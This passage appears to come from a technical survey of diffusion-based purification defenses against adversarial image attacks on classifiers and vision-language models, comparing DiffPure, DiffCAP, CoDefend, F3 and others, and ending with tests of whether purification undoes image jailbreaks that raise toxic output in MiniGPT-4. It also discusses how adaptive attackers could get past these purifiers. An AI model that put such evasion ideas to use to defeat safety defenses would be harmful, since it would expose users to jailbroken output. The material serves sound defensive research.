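JPEG's wave patterns help show why noise can hide the perturbation while preserving the picture. Random noise of 33 changes each pattern's coefficient by about 33, whether the pattern is coarse or fine. A block whose average brightness is 30 above the midpoint has a flat-tone coefficient of 240, so the noise changes it by only about 14%. An irregular perturbation of 16 per pixel changes each coefficient by about 16, which the noise hides. Coarse perturbations with the same per-pixel budget are harder to hide. If the attacker raises all 64 pixels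 of a block by 16, the flat-tone coefficient rises by 128, almost four times the noise.

Nie and colleagues proved a general version of the drowning argument. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Then

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \,\Vert\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Clean and attacked images therefore become steadily harder to tell apart as the noise grows. The theorem doesn't say how quickly, so it can't tell a defender how much noise is enough.

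They also derived a limit on how far the purified image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the clean image $x$. Written with the relative noise from the table above, it holds with high probability and reads

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \delta \rVert + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_\delta$ grows with the number of pixels and $C_s$ depends on how large the score can get. The last two terms grow with the noise level, which is a reason not to add too much. But the limit is lowest with no noise at all, where it equals the size of the perturbation, so it can't show that purification helps. It is also very loose. For a 256 by 256 color image at $t = 0.15$, the middle term alone is more than 20 times the size of a perturbation that uses a full budget of 4/255.

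Experiments suggest that neither explanation is enough alone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attacked InstructBLIP on 1,000 questions from VQAv2, cutting its score from 76.0 to 24.9. Adding random noise of up to 16 per color value left the score at 24.8, and noise of up to 32 raised it only to 31.3. In a similar test on the same model, DiffPure raised the score from 28.9 to 61.6. DiffPure may well have used stronger noise than Zhang, Xie and colleagues did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denoising.

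Nie and colleagues tried the opposite, moving attacked images toward natural ones without first noising them to $t^*$. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, robust accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 70.6% for full DiffPure. When they kept the initial noising but left the fresh noise out of the reverse steps, accuracy was 39.9%. The attackers in these tests knew about the purifier, and the researchers suspect that a purifier with less randomness is easier to attack. If so, some of DiffPure's protection in these tests came from its randomness. A later section covers how well the pull toward natural images itself holds up under attack.

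### The original results on classifiers

In 2022, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifiers on the standard benchmarks of the time. Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that includes versions of PGD. They computed gradients through the whole purifier and averaged them over 20 random runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured on 512 images.

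| Test | Noise level | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 87.5 | 65.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 64.0 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 0.15 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 66.5 | 35.5 |

DiffPure also protected better against unforeseen attacks than adversarial training did. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against small pixel changes kept 49.0% accuracy under those changes, but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image. An ordinary classifier with DiffPure in front of it kept 70.0% and 55.0%.

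DiffPure kept accuracy much higher when the attacker didn't know about the purifier. Against an attack that targeted only the ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet was 67.0%, almost the same as on clean images, compared with the 40.9% in the table for an attacker who did know. Accuracy also depended on which adaptive attack was used. On CIFAR-10, with the same classifier and noise level, it was 81.4% under an older attack called BPDA+EOT and 70.6% under AutoAttack. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier forward but uses a simple substitute for its gradient, and EOT (expectation over transformation) averages over random runs.

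The paper that introduced DiffPure describes two weaknesses in the method. Purification time grows in proportion to the noise level, and DiffPure can't repair changes to an image's colors because diffusion models are sensitive to color.

### Steering the result back toward the input

More noise removes more of the perturbation, but the reverse process then has more freedom to invent. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tried to get around this with guidance, in a method called GDMP (guided diffusion model for purification). At every reverse step they compare the current image $x^t$ with the suspect image noised to the same level, $x_{adv}^t$, and shift the step by

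$$-s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x^t} D(x^t, x_{adv}^t)$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance, such as the average squared difference, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ sets the strength. The suspect image is a sensible target because it differs from the unknown clean image by only a few brightness levels per pixel. With $s$ too small the result drifts away from the original, and with $s$ too large the perturbation comes back.

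Purifying the same image several times with moderate noise worked better than a single pass with strong noise. A perturbation that survives one round may be removed in the next. But accuracy fell again after too many rounds, because small changes to the original image add up.

GDMP reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on ImageNet under PGD. It looks weaker against BPDA+EOT, for which *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of 76.2% for GDMP and 81.4% for DiffPure.

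One possible reason is the guidance itself. If $D$ is the squared difference, its gradient contains $x_{adv}^t$, which contains the perturbation multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so every guided step puts a little of the perturbation back. *MimicDiffusion* (2023) raises this objection and proposes imitating the path that the process would take from a clean image. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) steers the reverse process with a classifier that already resists attacks. This is hard to apply to a VLM, which answers open-ended questions and has no fixed list of labels.

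### Likelihood maximization and one-step denoising

Likelihood maximization never replaces the image with a noisy version. It keeps the suspect image and repeatedly adjusts it to make it more probable:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x \log p(x), \qquad \log p(x) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x(t),t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + C$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ is a constant that the method ignores. A diffusion model can't directly compute the probability of an image, so the method uses the model's accuracy at estimating noise as a proxy. The purifier adds noise to a copy of the image, measures the network's error in estimating that noise, and changes the original in the direction that reduces it.

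This method relies entirely on the pull toward natural images. Zhang, Bi and colleagues report that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 71.7%, about the same as DiffPure's, and that it takes 0.25 seconds per image instead of 2.22. But on ImageNet at 4/255, its robust accuracy was only 18.7%, compared with 44.4% for DiffPure. In a separate measurement on 512 ImageNet pictures, the diffusion model gave clean and attacked versions nearly the same estimated probability. This may explain the low accuracy, since the adjustments would then have little to guide them toward removing the perturbation.

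One-step denoising keeps DiffPure's forward noising and replaces the long way back with a single calculation. Since the network estimates all of the noise at once, the purifier can solve the forward formula for the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x(t^*) - \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon_\theta(x(t^*),t^*)}{\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}}$$

At $t^* = 0.15$, denoising in a single step runs the network once instead of 150 times. However, it blurs the image, because the estimate averages over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one. If a small letter could be an E or an F, the result is a mixture of the two, whereas the full reverse process would produce one or the other. A single step also removes the randomness of the reverse process, which seemed to matter in the tests by Nie and colleagues. An adaptive attack also takes less computation, since the attacker has to differentiate through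 only one network pass. A compromise between one step and 150 is to take a few longer steps. DiffCAP, the purifier by Fu and colleagues, moves back in steps of 0.015, so it would need ten steps from 0.15.

### Purifying the embedding instead of the pixels

CLIPure, Zhang, Bi and colleagues' own method, cleans the vector that CLIP computes from an image, without changing the pixels. CLIP classifies an image by comparing this vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. One version, CLIPure-Diff, raises the vector's probability with a small diffusion model that OpenAI trained on CLIP vectors for its image generator DALL-E 2. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses no diffusion model and changes the vector in ten steps to increase its cosine similarity to the vector of the unfinished sentence "a photo of a."

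An appendix to the CLIPure paper now withdraws its initial claims that CLIPure-Cos kept 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best adversarially trained classifier, and took only 14% longer than plain CLIP. Each purification step uses a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient. The researchers' code had left out the setting that makes this possible, so their attacks were missing part of the gradient.

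Repeat tests used Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos kept 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff averaged about 60% accuracy over 13 datasets but fell to 0.1% under BPDA.

The appendix also explains why CLIPure-Cos had seemed not to lower accuracy on clean images. The gradient of cosine similarity is always at right angles to the vector. With the researchers' very large step size, each step moved the vector far to one side and the next moved it back, so after ten steps it pointed in almost its original direction. The purifier had barely changed the vector, so clean accuracy stayed the same and the perturbation remained.

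CLIPure changes only the class token, one vector that summarizes the whole image, but VLMs like LLaVA generate their answers from the patch vectors. Fu and colleagues think this mismatch is why CLIPure failed in their captioning tests. On COCO at 2/255, LLaVA's caption score was 4.0 without a defense, 4.9 with CLIPure and 108.4 with DiffPure. To protect a VLM, a method that works in CLIP's vector space would have to clean every vector the language model receives.

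### Training the denoiser on attacked images

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains its network on pairs of attacked and clean images, whereas DiffPure's network is trained without attacked images. It starts from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions and saves computation by working on a compressed version of the image. During training, the network receives the attacked image as a reference, together with the instruction "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details", and learns to remove noise added to the clean version. As in GDMP, the attacked image guides the result, but CODEFEND's network learns during training which part of that image to ignore.

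The extra training was necessary. It raised the similarity between the purified images and the clean originals, measured on the vectors of a vision encoder, from 0.50 with the original InstructPix2Pix to 0.84. CoDefend also uses a language model to write a protective phrase that is put in front of the user's question.

Zhu and colleagues trained the purifier only on images from an attack designed against Google's Bard chatbot, then tested it on other attacks to see whether it could handle unfamiliar ones. VLAttack and BSA are designed to cause any wrong answer, while the transfer attack is meant to produce a chosen description. The table gives the percentage of questions about attacked images that were answered correctly.

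| Model and attack | No defense | DiffPure | CoDefend, image only | CoDefend, image and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.4 | 44.5 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| BLIP, transfer attack | 53.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 |
| BLIP-2, transfer attack | 37.1 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer attack | 66.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

DiffPure did worse than no defense in three of the five rows. CoDefend's purifier did better than no defense in every row, though by only about 2 points in two of them. The protective phrase lowered accuracy in all three BLIP tests. Each row appears to be based on 119 to 151 images, judging from the percentages, so differences of a few points mean little.

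Without a defense, the transfer attack produced the attacker's chosen description for 77% to 98% of the images, depending on the model. DiffPure and CoDefend both cut this to zero, but CoDefend keeps the picture more useful. On clean images, DiffPure lowered a measure of how well LLaVA's captions match the picture from 95.1 to 79.5, while CoDefend's purifier lowered it only to 91.0.

None of these attackers knew about the purifier. An adaptive attacker might be effective against a network that takes the attacked image as input at every step, because the perturbation can act on the denoiser directly.

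### F3, a purifier that only adds noise

Zhang, Xie and colleagues built F3 for VLMs, and it uses no diffusion model. It relies on the VLM's attention, the weights that determine how much each image vector contributes to the next word. They noticed that adding random noise to an attacked image barely improves the VLM's answers, but brings its attention closer to what it would be for the clean image. F3 uses the attention from the noisy image as a target.

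It first adds random noise of up to 16/255 to a copy of the image and records the model's attention $A$ for that copy. It then computes the gradient

$$g = \nabla_{x'}\,\lVert A(x') - A(x' + \text{noise}) \rVert$$

for the suspect image $x'$, and moves each pixel value against its gradient by up to 32/255. The resulting image looks noisier than the attacked one, so F3 doesn't pull it toward natural images in any visible sense.

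On the 1,000 attacked VQAv2 questions, F3 raised InstructBLIP's score from 24.9 to 54.7, but it lowered the score on clean images from 76.0 to 63.3. In a direct comparison, DiffPure scored 61.6 and F3 scored 52.5, but each answer took about 50 times as long with DiffPure as with no defense, and about 4 times as long with F3. On questions about ImageNet pictures, F3 scored higher than DiffPure, with 65.1% to 59.9% on attacked images and 72.8% to 62.3% on clean ones.

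The researchers also tested F3 against an adaptive attack, using 20 steps, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and gradients averaged over ten random runs. LLaVA scored 60.2 with F3 and 33.0 with JPEG, compared with 76.2 on clean images. However, F3 computes a gradient during purification, so a full attack on it needs second derivatives, the step that went wrong in CLIPure's first tests. A test with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would show whether these scores hold.

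F3 also needs the VLM's weights to compute the gradient, so it can't protect a model that the defender can reach only through a company's interface. Because attention depends on the question as well as the image, F3 has to purify the same image again for every new question. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

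## Choosing how much noise to add

A defender using a diffusion purifier has to set its noise level without knowing how strong the next attack will be. Under-purification happens when there is too little noise and part of the perturbation survives. If there is too much, the reverse process has to regenerate so much of the picture that the result may show something else, which is called over-purification.

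The theorem that noise makes clean and attacked images more alike addresses only under-purification. As *NADD* (2026) notes, it doesn't guarantee that the restored image belongs to the same class as the original. At $t = 1$, the two noisy images are practically indistinguishable because both are pure noise, so the purifier would return an image unrelated to the original.

### Too little and too much

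Nie and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. As they raised the noise level, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best level ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack, and was highest for the attack that slightly bends the image. Under BPDA+EOT, raising the level from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

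The right level also depends on what the model has to recognize. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses in portraits, Nie and colleagues used levels as high as 0.5, which gives the relative noise a standard deviation of about 435 on the 0-to-255 scale. The classifier still classified 93.8% of clean images and 90.6% of attacked ones correctly. A diffusion model trained only on faces can probably rebuild a plausible face from very little information, and glasses are a large feature. VLMs can tolerate much less noise because users ask them about small details in all kinds of pictures.

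Even images from the same dataset can need different amounts of noise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small photograph of a dog as an example. After DiffPure purifies it at a noise level of 0.1, a classifier labels it "frog". At 0.06 the classifier labels it correctly, although a person may see no difference between the two purified versions. For another image, 0.1 was too low to remove the perturbation.

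For VLMs, Fu and colleagues compared DiffPure at two fixed noise levels with their own DiffCAP, which chooses a level for each image. They tested both methods on LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs. The table shows how many CIDEr points DiffPure scored below DiffCAP at each attack budget.

| Attack budget | DiffPure at 0.020 | DiffPure at 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| 4/255 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
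| 8/255 | 18.2 | 11.7 |

At 0.020, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels, slightly more than the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. That was enough against the two weaker attacks, where 0.020 beat 0.075 by 6 points, but it lost by 6.5 points against the strongest attack. The gap at 0.075 hardly changes with the budget, which suggests that it comes mostly from lost detail rather than surviving perturbation. The attack at 8/255 also used BPDA, so the budget is not the only difference between the last row and the others.

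Purification can leave an image further from the clean original than the attack did. The signal-to-noise ratios that Fu and colleagues report for the COCO images they attacked at 4/255 correspond to a typical difference from the original of about 14 brightness levels after DiffPure and 8 after DiffCAP. The attack changed no value by more than 4. The purifier replaces a small error that the model is very sensitive to with a larger one that has little effect on its output.

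### DiffCAP's stopping rule

DiffCAP gradually adds noise to an image and tracks changes in its embedding, the vector that an image encoder outputs. By default, the encoder is a small version of CLIP with 88 million parameters.

1. Compute the embedding of the suspect image.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 and compute the embedding of the noisier image.
3. Compare the new embedding with the previous one. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, repeat step 2.
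4. Once the similarity reaches 0.96, stop adding noise.
5. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, in steps of 0.015, and give the result to the VLM.

If the similarities after the first three steps are 0.78, 0.91 and 0.97, DiffCAP stops adding noise at a level of about 0.03 and starts denoising.

The rule relies on the fragility that Malik and colleagues observed when they added noise to attacked images. The first bit of noise disrupts the perturbation, so the embedding changes a lot. Once the perturbation has lost its effect, more noise should change the embedding much less. But the rule checks only whether the embedding has stopped changing much. If an attacker built a perturbation that noise barely affects, successive embeddings could be similar from the start, and DiffCAP would stop adding noise with the perturbation still in place.

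DiffCAP also isn't fully automatic. For attacks with budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of 0.04 by hand, so a defender has to guess the budget. They report that DiffCAP's denoising takes less than a third as long as DiffPure's. Since denoising time grows with the noise level, DiffCAP probably stops below 0.025 on most images when it has no minimum. With the minimum, the level would then usually be 0.04 or slightly more, whatever the image.

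At 8/255, DiffPure at 0.020 was compared with a version of DiffCAP that never went below 0.04, so some of the 18-point gap probably comes from the researchers' knowledge of the budget. The researchers tested no fixed level between 0.020 and 0.075, and a defender who chose 0.04 for every image might do about as well as DiffCAP.

### Calibrating the threshold

To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues took 100 random images from each benchmark and paired each image with an attacked version. They added noise to both versions in the usual steps. At each step they computed the similarity between each image's current and previous embeddings, which gave one set of similarities for clean images and one for attacked images.

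At first the two sets differ because attacked embeddings move more than clean ones. Calibration continues until the two sets appear to come from the same distribution. The average similarity of the clean images at that step becomes the threshold. An attacked image should then respond to further noise as a clean one would.

The threshold was stable at 0.958 ± 0.003 across tests with 100, 200 or 300 pairs and three random selections. Five versions of CLIP gave values from 0.956 to 0.967. The threshold varied slightly more with the type of image, from 0.95 for ImageNet photographs to 0.97 for black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of objects. Fu and colleagues suggest that photographs settle sooner because their colors and textures carry redundant information.

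Using the wrong one of these values cost little. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent under attack at 4/255.

| Images | No defense | DiffPure | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.96 | Threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.0 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Sketches | 0.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 53.1 |

A higher threshold generally means more noise, so photographs did better with less noise and sketches with more. On handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs, a threshold of 0.96 gave 79.6% and the calibrated value of 0.97 gave 80.9%. Without a purifier, CLIP scored 75.2% on the clean digits, so purification seems to have not only removed the perturbation but also made the digits easier to classify.

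The threshold has to be chosen together with the step size, because images further apart in noise level usually have less similar embeddings. DiffCAP can stop too late if the steps are large and the threshold is high. It can stop too early if the steps are small and the threshold is low, since consecutive images then have similar embeddings even while the perturbation is still active. At a threshold of 0.96, steps from 0.005 to 0.015 all beat DiffPure. The exact schedule mattered less, and scores changed by at most half a point when Fu and colleagues shortened the steps as the noise grew.

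### Estimating the level from the score

Sun and colleagues choose the level before adding any purifying noise, in a method called SSNI. It uses the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The score tends to be large for images that are far from ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 its size grew with the attacker's budget. SSNI averages the score over several low noise levels, measures the length $S(x)$ of the result, and sets

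$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{S(x)-\mu}{c}\right)}$$

where $t^*$ is DiffPure's usual level, $b$ is an adjustment that allows the result to exceed $t^*$, $\mu$ is the average of $S$ over 5,000 clean images, and $c$ controls how sharply the level rises. A typical clean image, with $S(x) = \mu$, gets half the maximum level. An image with a much larger score gets nearly all of it.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SSNI raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 48.0% to 48.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.3% and robust accuracy from 30.3% to 33.7%. The attackers in both tests knew about the purifier, including SSNI's choice of noise level.

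The gains may not carry over to the inputs that AI agents receive. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) found that, on rendered pages of an online shop, noise levels estimated from the image gave no more robustness than a fixed level that reduced performance on clean images by the same amount.

### Scores against attackers who don't know the purifier

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against grey-box attackers on 500 images from each of four benchmarks. Besides COCO and VQAv2, they used Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, and TextVQA, whose questions are about words in photographs.

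They compared DiffCAP with DiffPure at 0.075 and with JPEG-DL, a form of JPEG compression with trained settings. They also tested LLaVA with TeCoA and FARE, two vision encoders retrained on perturbed images. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions and percentages for questions, all at a budget of 4/255 except in the last row.

| Defense | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
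| None | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 35.3 | 19.5 | 31.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE | 40.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 10.9 |
| JPEG-DL | 77.2 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 105.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 116.9 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 28.9 |
| None, no attack | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |

After purification with DiffCAP, LLaVA described attacked COCO images as well as it described clean ones without a defense. On TextVQA, it recovered only about three quarters of its normal accuracy. DiffPure did little better than JPEG-DL on TextVQA, and it did worse against attacks of size 2/255, where it scored 22.0% compared with 27.2% for JPEG-DL. Over-purification damages text more than objects because a denoiser can easily redraw the thin strokes of letters as something else.

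DiffCAP also outperformed DiffPure on OpenFlamingo. Under attack at 4/255, the model's COCO score rose from 1.1 to 72.3 with DiffPure and to 78.4 with DiffCAP, close to its 79.7 on clean images.

The table makes the difference between purifiers and retrained encoders look larger than it is, because a grey-box attacker can use the gradients of a retrained encoder, which is part of the model, while the purifier stays hidden. The table therefore shows how well a secret purifier works, but it doesn't show which defense would be stronger if attackers knew about both.

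At 16/255, JPEG-DL failed almost completely, and LLaVA's COCO score fell to 5.0. DiffPure kept the score at 100.0 and DiffCAP at 109.7, with the hand-set minimum in place. Diffusion's advantage over compression therefore grows with the perturbation budget, probably because a larger perturbation exceeds more of JPEG's rounding steps, while the noise added at 0.075 is still about twice the perturbation's size.

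Another group, Lin and colleagues, reproduced part of these results by running DiffCAP at its published settings on 1,000 images each from two classification benchmarks. Under attack at 4/255, they measured accuracy of 80.5% on Caltech-101 and 80.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with the published 80.9% and 81.1%. They did not repeat the caption tests. Fu and colleagues also report that DiffCAP is faster than DiffPure, undid a jailbreak in a small test and held up against some adaptive attacks. Later sections examine these claims.

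### The recovery theorem

Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP with a theorem about a classifier $h$ that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an image. Under the theorem's assumptions, adding noise beyond some level $t_{\min}$ cancels the attack, in the sense that $h$ assigns the correct label more often than any other across many noisy copies of the attacked image.

The proof adapts a result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Suppose that the classifier gives noisy copies of the clean image the correct label with probability at least $p_1$, and any other label with probability at most $p_2$. A perturbation $\delta$ then can't change the most common label as long as

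$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}} \;>\; \frac{2\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

The left side is the relative noise from the previous section. On the right, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With the usual schedule, solving for $t$ gives

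$$0.1\,t_{\min} + 9.95\,t_{\min}^2 = M, \qquad M = \log\left(1+\left(\frac{2\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\right)^2\right)$$

For example, an attack might use its full budget of 2/255 on every value of a 224 by 224 color image. On pixels scaled from −1 to 1, each of the 150,528 values changes by 0.0157, so the perturbation has a length of 6.09. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the right side of the inequality is 4.75, $M$ is 3.16 and $t_{\min}$ is about 0.56.

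A $t_{\min}$ of 0.56 is more than seven times the 0.075 that DiffPure used on the same benchmarks, and DiffCAP usually stops well below 0.56. At 0.56, the relative noise has a standard deviation of about 605 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than twice the whole range from black to white. For a budget of 4/255, $t_{\min}$ rises to 0.67.

The number is so high because the theorem covers every perturbation of a given length, and small changes to many pixels add up to a long one. Changing every pixel value by 2 brightness levels produces a perturbation as long as changing a single value by 776 levels. Random noise has the same spread in every direction, so it must be very strong to mask a perturbation of that length if the classifier responds only to the perturbation's direction. Real perturbations are probably much easier to disrupt.

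The theorem has three further assumptions:

- **Scaling.** Multiplying all pixel values by the same positive number must not change the label. Real encoders don't satisfy this exactly, and at 0.56 the forward formula shrinks the picture's values to about a fifth. The assumption does little harm, however, because a defender can scale the noisy image back up before classifying it.

- **The schedule.** The smallest value of the noise schedule, $\beta_{\min}$, must be at least $M$, which ensures that $t_{\min}$ lies within the process. Fu and colleagues set $\beta_{\min}$ to 0.1, far below the 3.16 in the example. At that setting, the condition would hold only for budgets up to about 0.14/255, less than one brightness level. But the condition is stricter than necessary. $t_{\min}$ stays within the process whenever $M$ is at most 10.05, the integral of the whole schedule, so this part of the theorem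 is easy to repair.

- **The probabilities.** The bounds $p_1$ and $p_2$ must hold at every noise level from 0 to 1. At $t = 1$ the relative noise has a standard deviation of about 19,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, and no classifier could find the correct label 90% of the time.

The probability assumption is the hardest to repair. The proof uses the probabilities only at the noise level where the defender stops, but at 0.56 a classifier would still have to be right 90% of the time on images almost completely covered by noise. A classifier could plausibly be 90% accurate at lower levels, but the formula would then require higher accuracy. At 0.075, the error rate would have to be about one in $10^{124}$.

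Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion is about the most common label across many noisy images, but DiffCAP produces one denoised image, and a VLM writes free text about it.

Fu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the embedding changes between successive noise levels, and show that the bound shrinks as the noise grows. The bound is proportional to $\beta(t)$ divided by the relative noise. This ratio is 6.7 at a noise level of 0.01, 6.3 at 0.05 and 6.1 at 0.1, so it barely changes over the range where DiffCAP stops. The bound also applies only beyond $t_{\min}$, where they assume the encoder responds smoothly. It therefore can't explain why embeddings settle so early in the experiments.

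The recovery theorem still gives a reason to expect that, if the classifier tolerates noise well, enough noise will make a perturbation irrelevant before it makes the picture unrecognizable. It also shows that doubling the perturbation budget doubles the relative noise required, which fits with a noise level of 0.020 failing at a budget of 8/255. Only the measurements support the value of 0.96 and the low noise levels at which DiffCAP stops.

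## Testing whether purification stops jailbreaks

To test whether purification stops a jailbreak, a tester runs the same harmful prompts with a clean image, an attacked image, and the attacked image after purification, and compares how often the model produces harmful text. Caption scores can't replace this test because they measure how well the model recognizes a purified picture, not whether it has gone back to refusing harmful requests.

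The clean image is the baseline because a purifier changes only the picture. At best it returns the model to its ordinary behavior, which may already be bad. If $C$, $A$ and $P$ are the rates of harmful output with the clean, attacked and purified images, the share of the attack's effect that the purifier removed is

$$R = \frac{A - P}{A - C}$$

If purification lowers the rate from 60% to 45% and the clean image gives 40%, the 15-point drop removes three quarters of the 20 points the attack added. $R$ can mislead because it rises with the strength of the attack even if the purified image stays equally harmful, so the remaining excess, $P - C$, is worth reporting too.

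### DiffPure against the toxicity attack

Wang and colleagues, citing Qi and colleagues, write that DiffPure doesn't fully counteract perturbation attacks on VLMs. They purified Qi and colleagues' jailbreak images and measured how much of the images' effect on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 remained.

They used a public diffusion model for ImageNet pictures and combined each image with 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the success rates in percent, as measured with Perspective API, with $R$ in brackets. The rate for the clean image was 34.8%.

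| Attack budget | Attacked | Purified at 0.05 | Purified at 0.1 | Purified at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 (46%) | 37.6 (85%) | 37.7 (85%) |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 (57%) | 43.8 (63%) | 42.3 (70%) |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 (70%) | 42.1 (77%) | 44.1 (71%) |

At a noise level of 0.05, the success rate after DiffPure is about 45% in all three rows, which leaves about 10 points of excess each time. $R$ rises from 46% to 70% with larger perturbations only because the stronger attacks had higher success rates before purification, so the rise doesn't mean that DiffPure copes better with them.

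More noise helped most against the weakest attack, where a noise level of 0.1 cut the excess to about 3 points. Against the two stronger attacks, 7 to 9 points remained even at the higher levels. No setting returned the model to its baseline.

The 1,200 prompts make these rates fairly precise for the images tested, with reported error margins of up to 1.6 points. But each row appears to rest on a single attack image, so the results might differ for other images, however many prompts are used. The clean and attacked rates also match those of Qi and colleagues to the decimal, so Wang and colleagues probably reused them. Any difference in how the two groups sampled or scored responses would then distort the comparison with the purified images.

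### What remains after purification

Wang and colleagues trace the remaining harm to random noise. Wang and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the clean image, without any attack, and MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic output rose:

| Standard deviation of the noise (0 to 255) | Toxic output (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8 |
| 15 | 38.5 |
| 30 | 44.1 |
| 50 | 46.3 |
| 75 | 44.1 |

After DiffPure at 0.05 was applied to the image with a noise of 30, the rate was 44.3%, so purification had not helped. One likely reason is that the denoiser at that setting is designed for noise of about 22 and may leave part of any stronger noise in the image.

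The attacked images had similar rates after purification. The researchers conclude that DiffPure at low noise levels turns a perturbation into something close to random noise, which weakens the model's safety by itself, rather than fully removing it.

To test this, they subtracted the clean image from the attacked one and from the purified one, and checked whether the differences followed a normal distribution. The first check was kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies far from its average:

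$$\mathrm{Kurt}[X] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If an attack moved every pixel value by exactly +16 or −16, equally often, the kurtosis would be 1. If it spread its changes evenly between those limits, it would be 1.8. Real perturbations usually have low values because PGD pushes many pixels to the edge of the budget and none beyond it.

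The second check, a quantile comparison, sorted the differences by size, compared each with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution, and calculated the root-mean-square gap. Wang and colleagues called a difference Gaussian-like if its kurtosis was between 3 and 6 and this root-mean-square gap was at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

The table averages their measurements over the three color channels. Size is the standard deviation of the difference from the clean image, in brightness levels.

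| Attack budget | Size, attacked | Size, purified at 0.05 | Size, purified at 0.1 | Kurtosis, attacked | Kurtosis, purified at 0.05 | Kurtosis, purified at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 32/255 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
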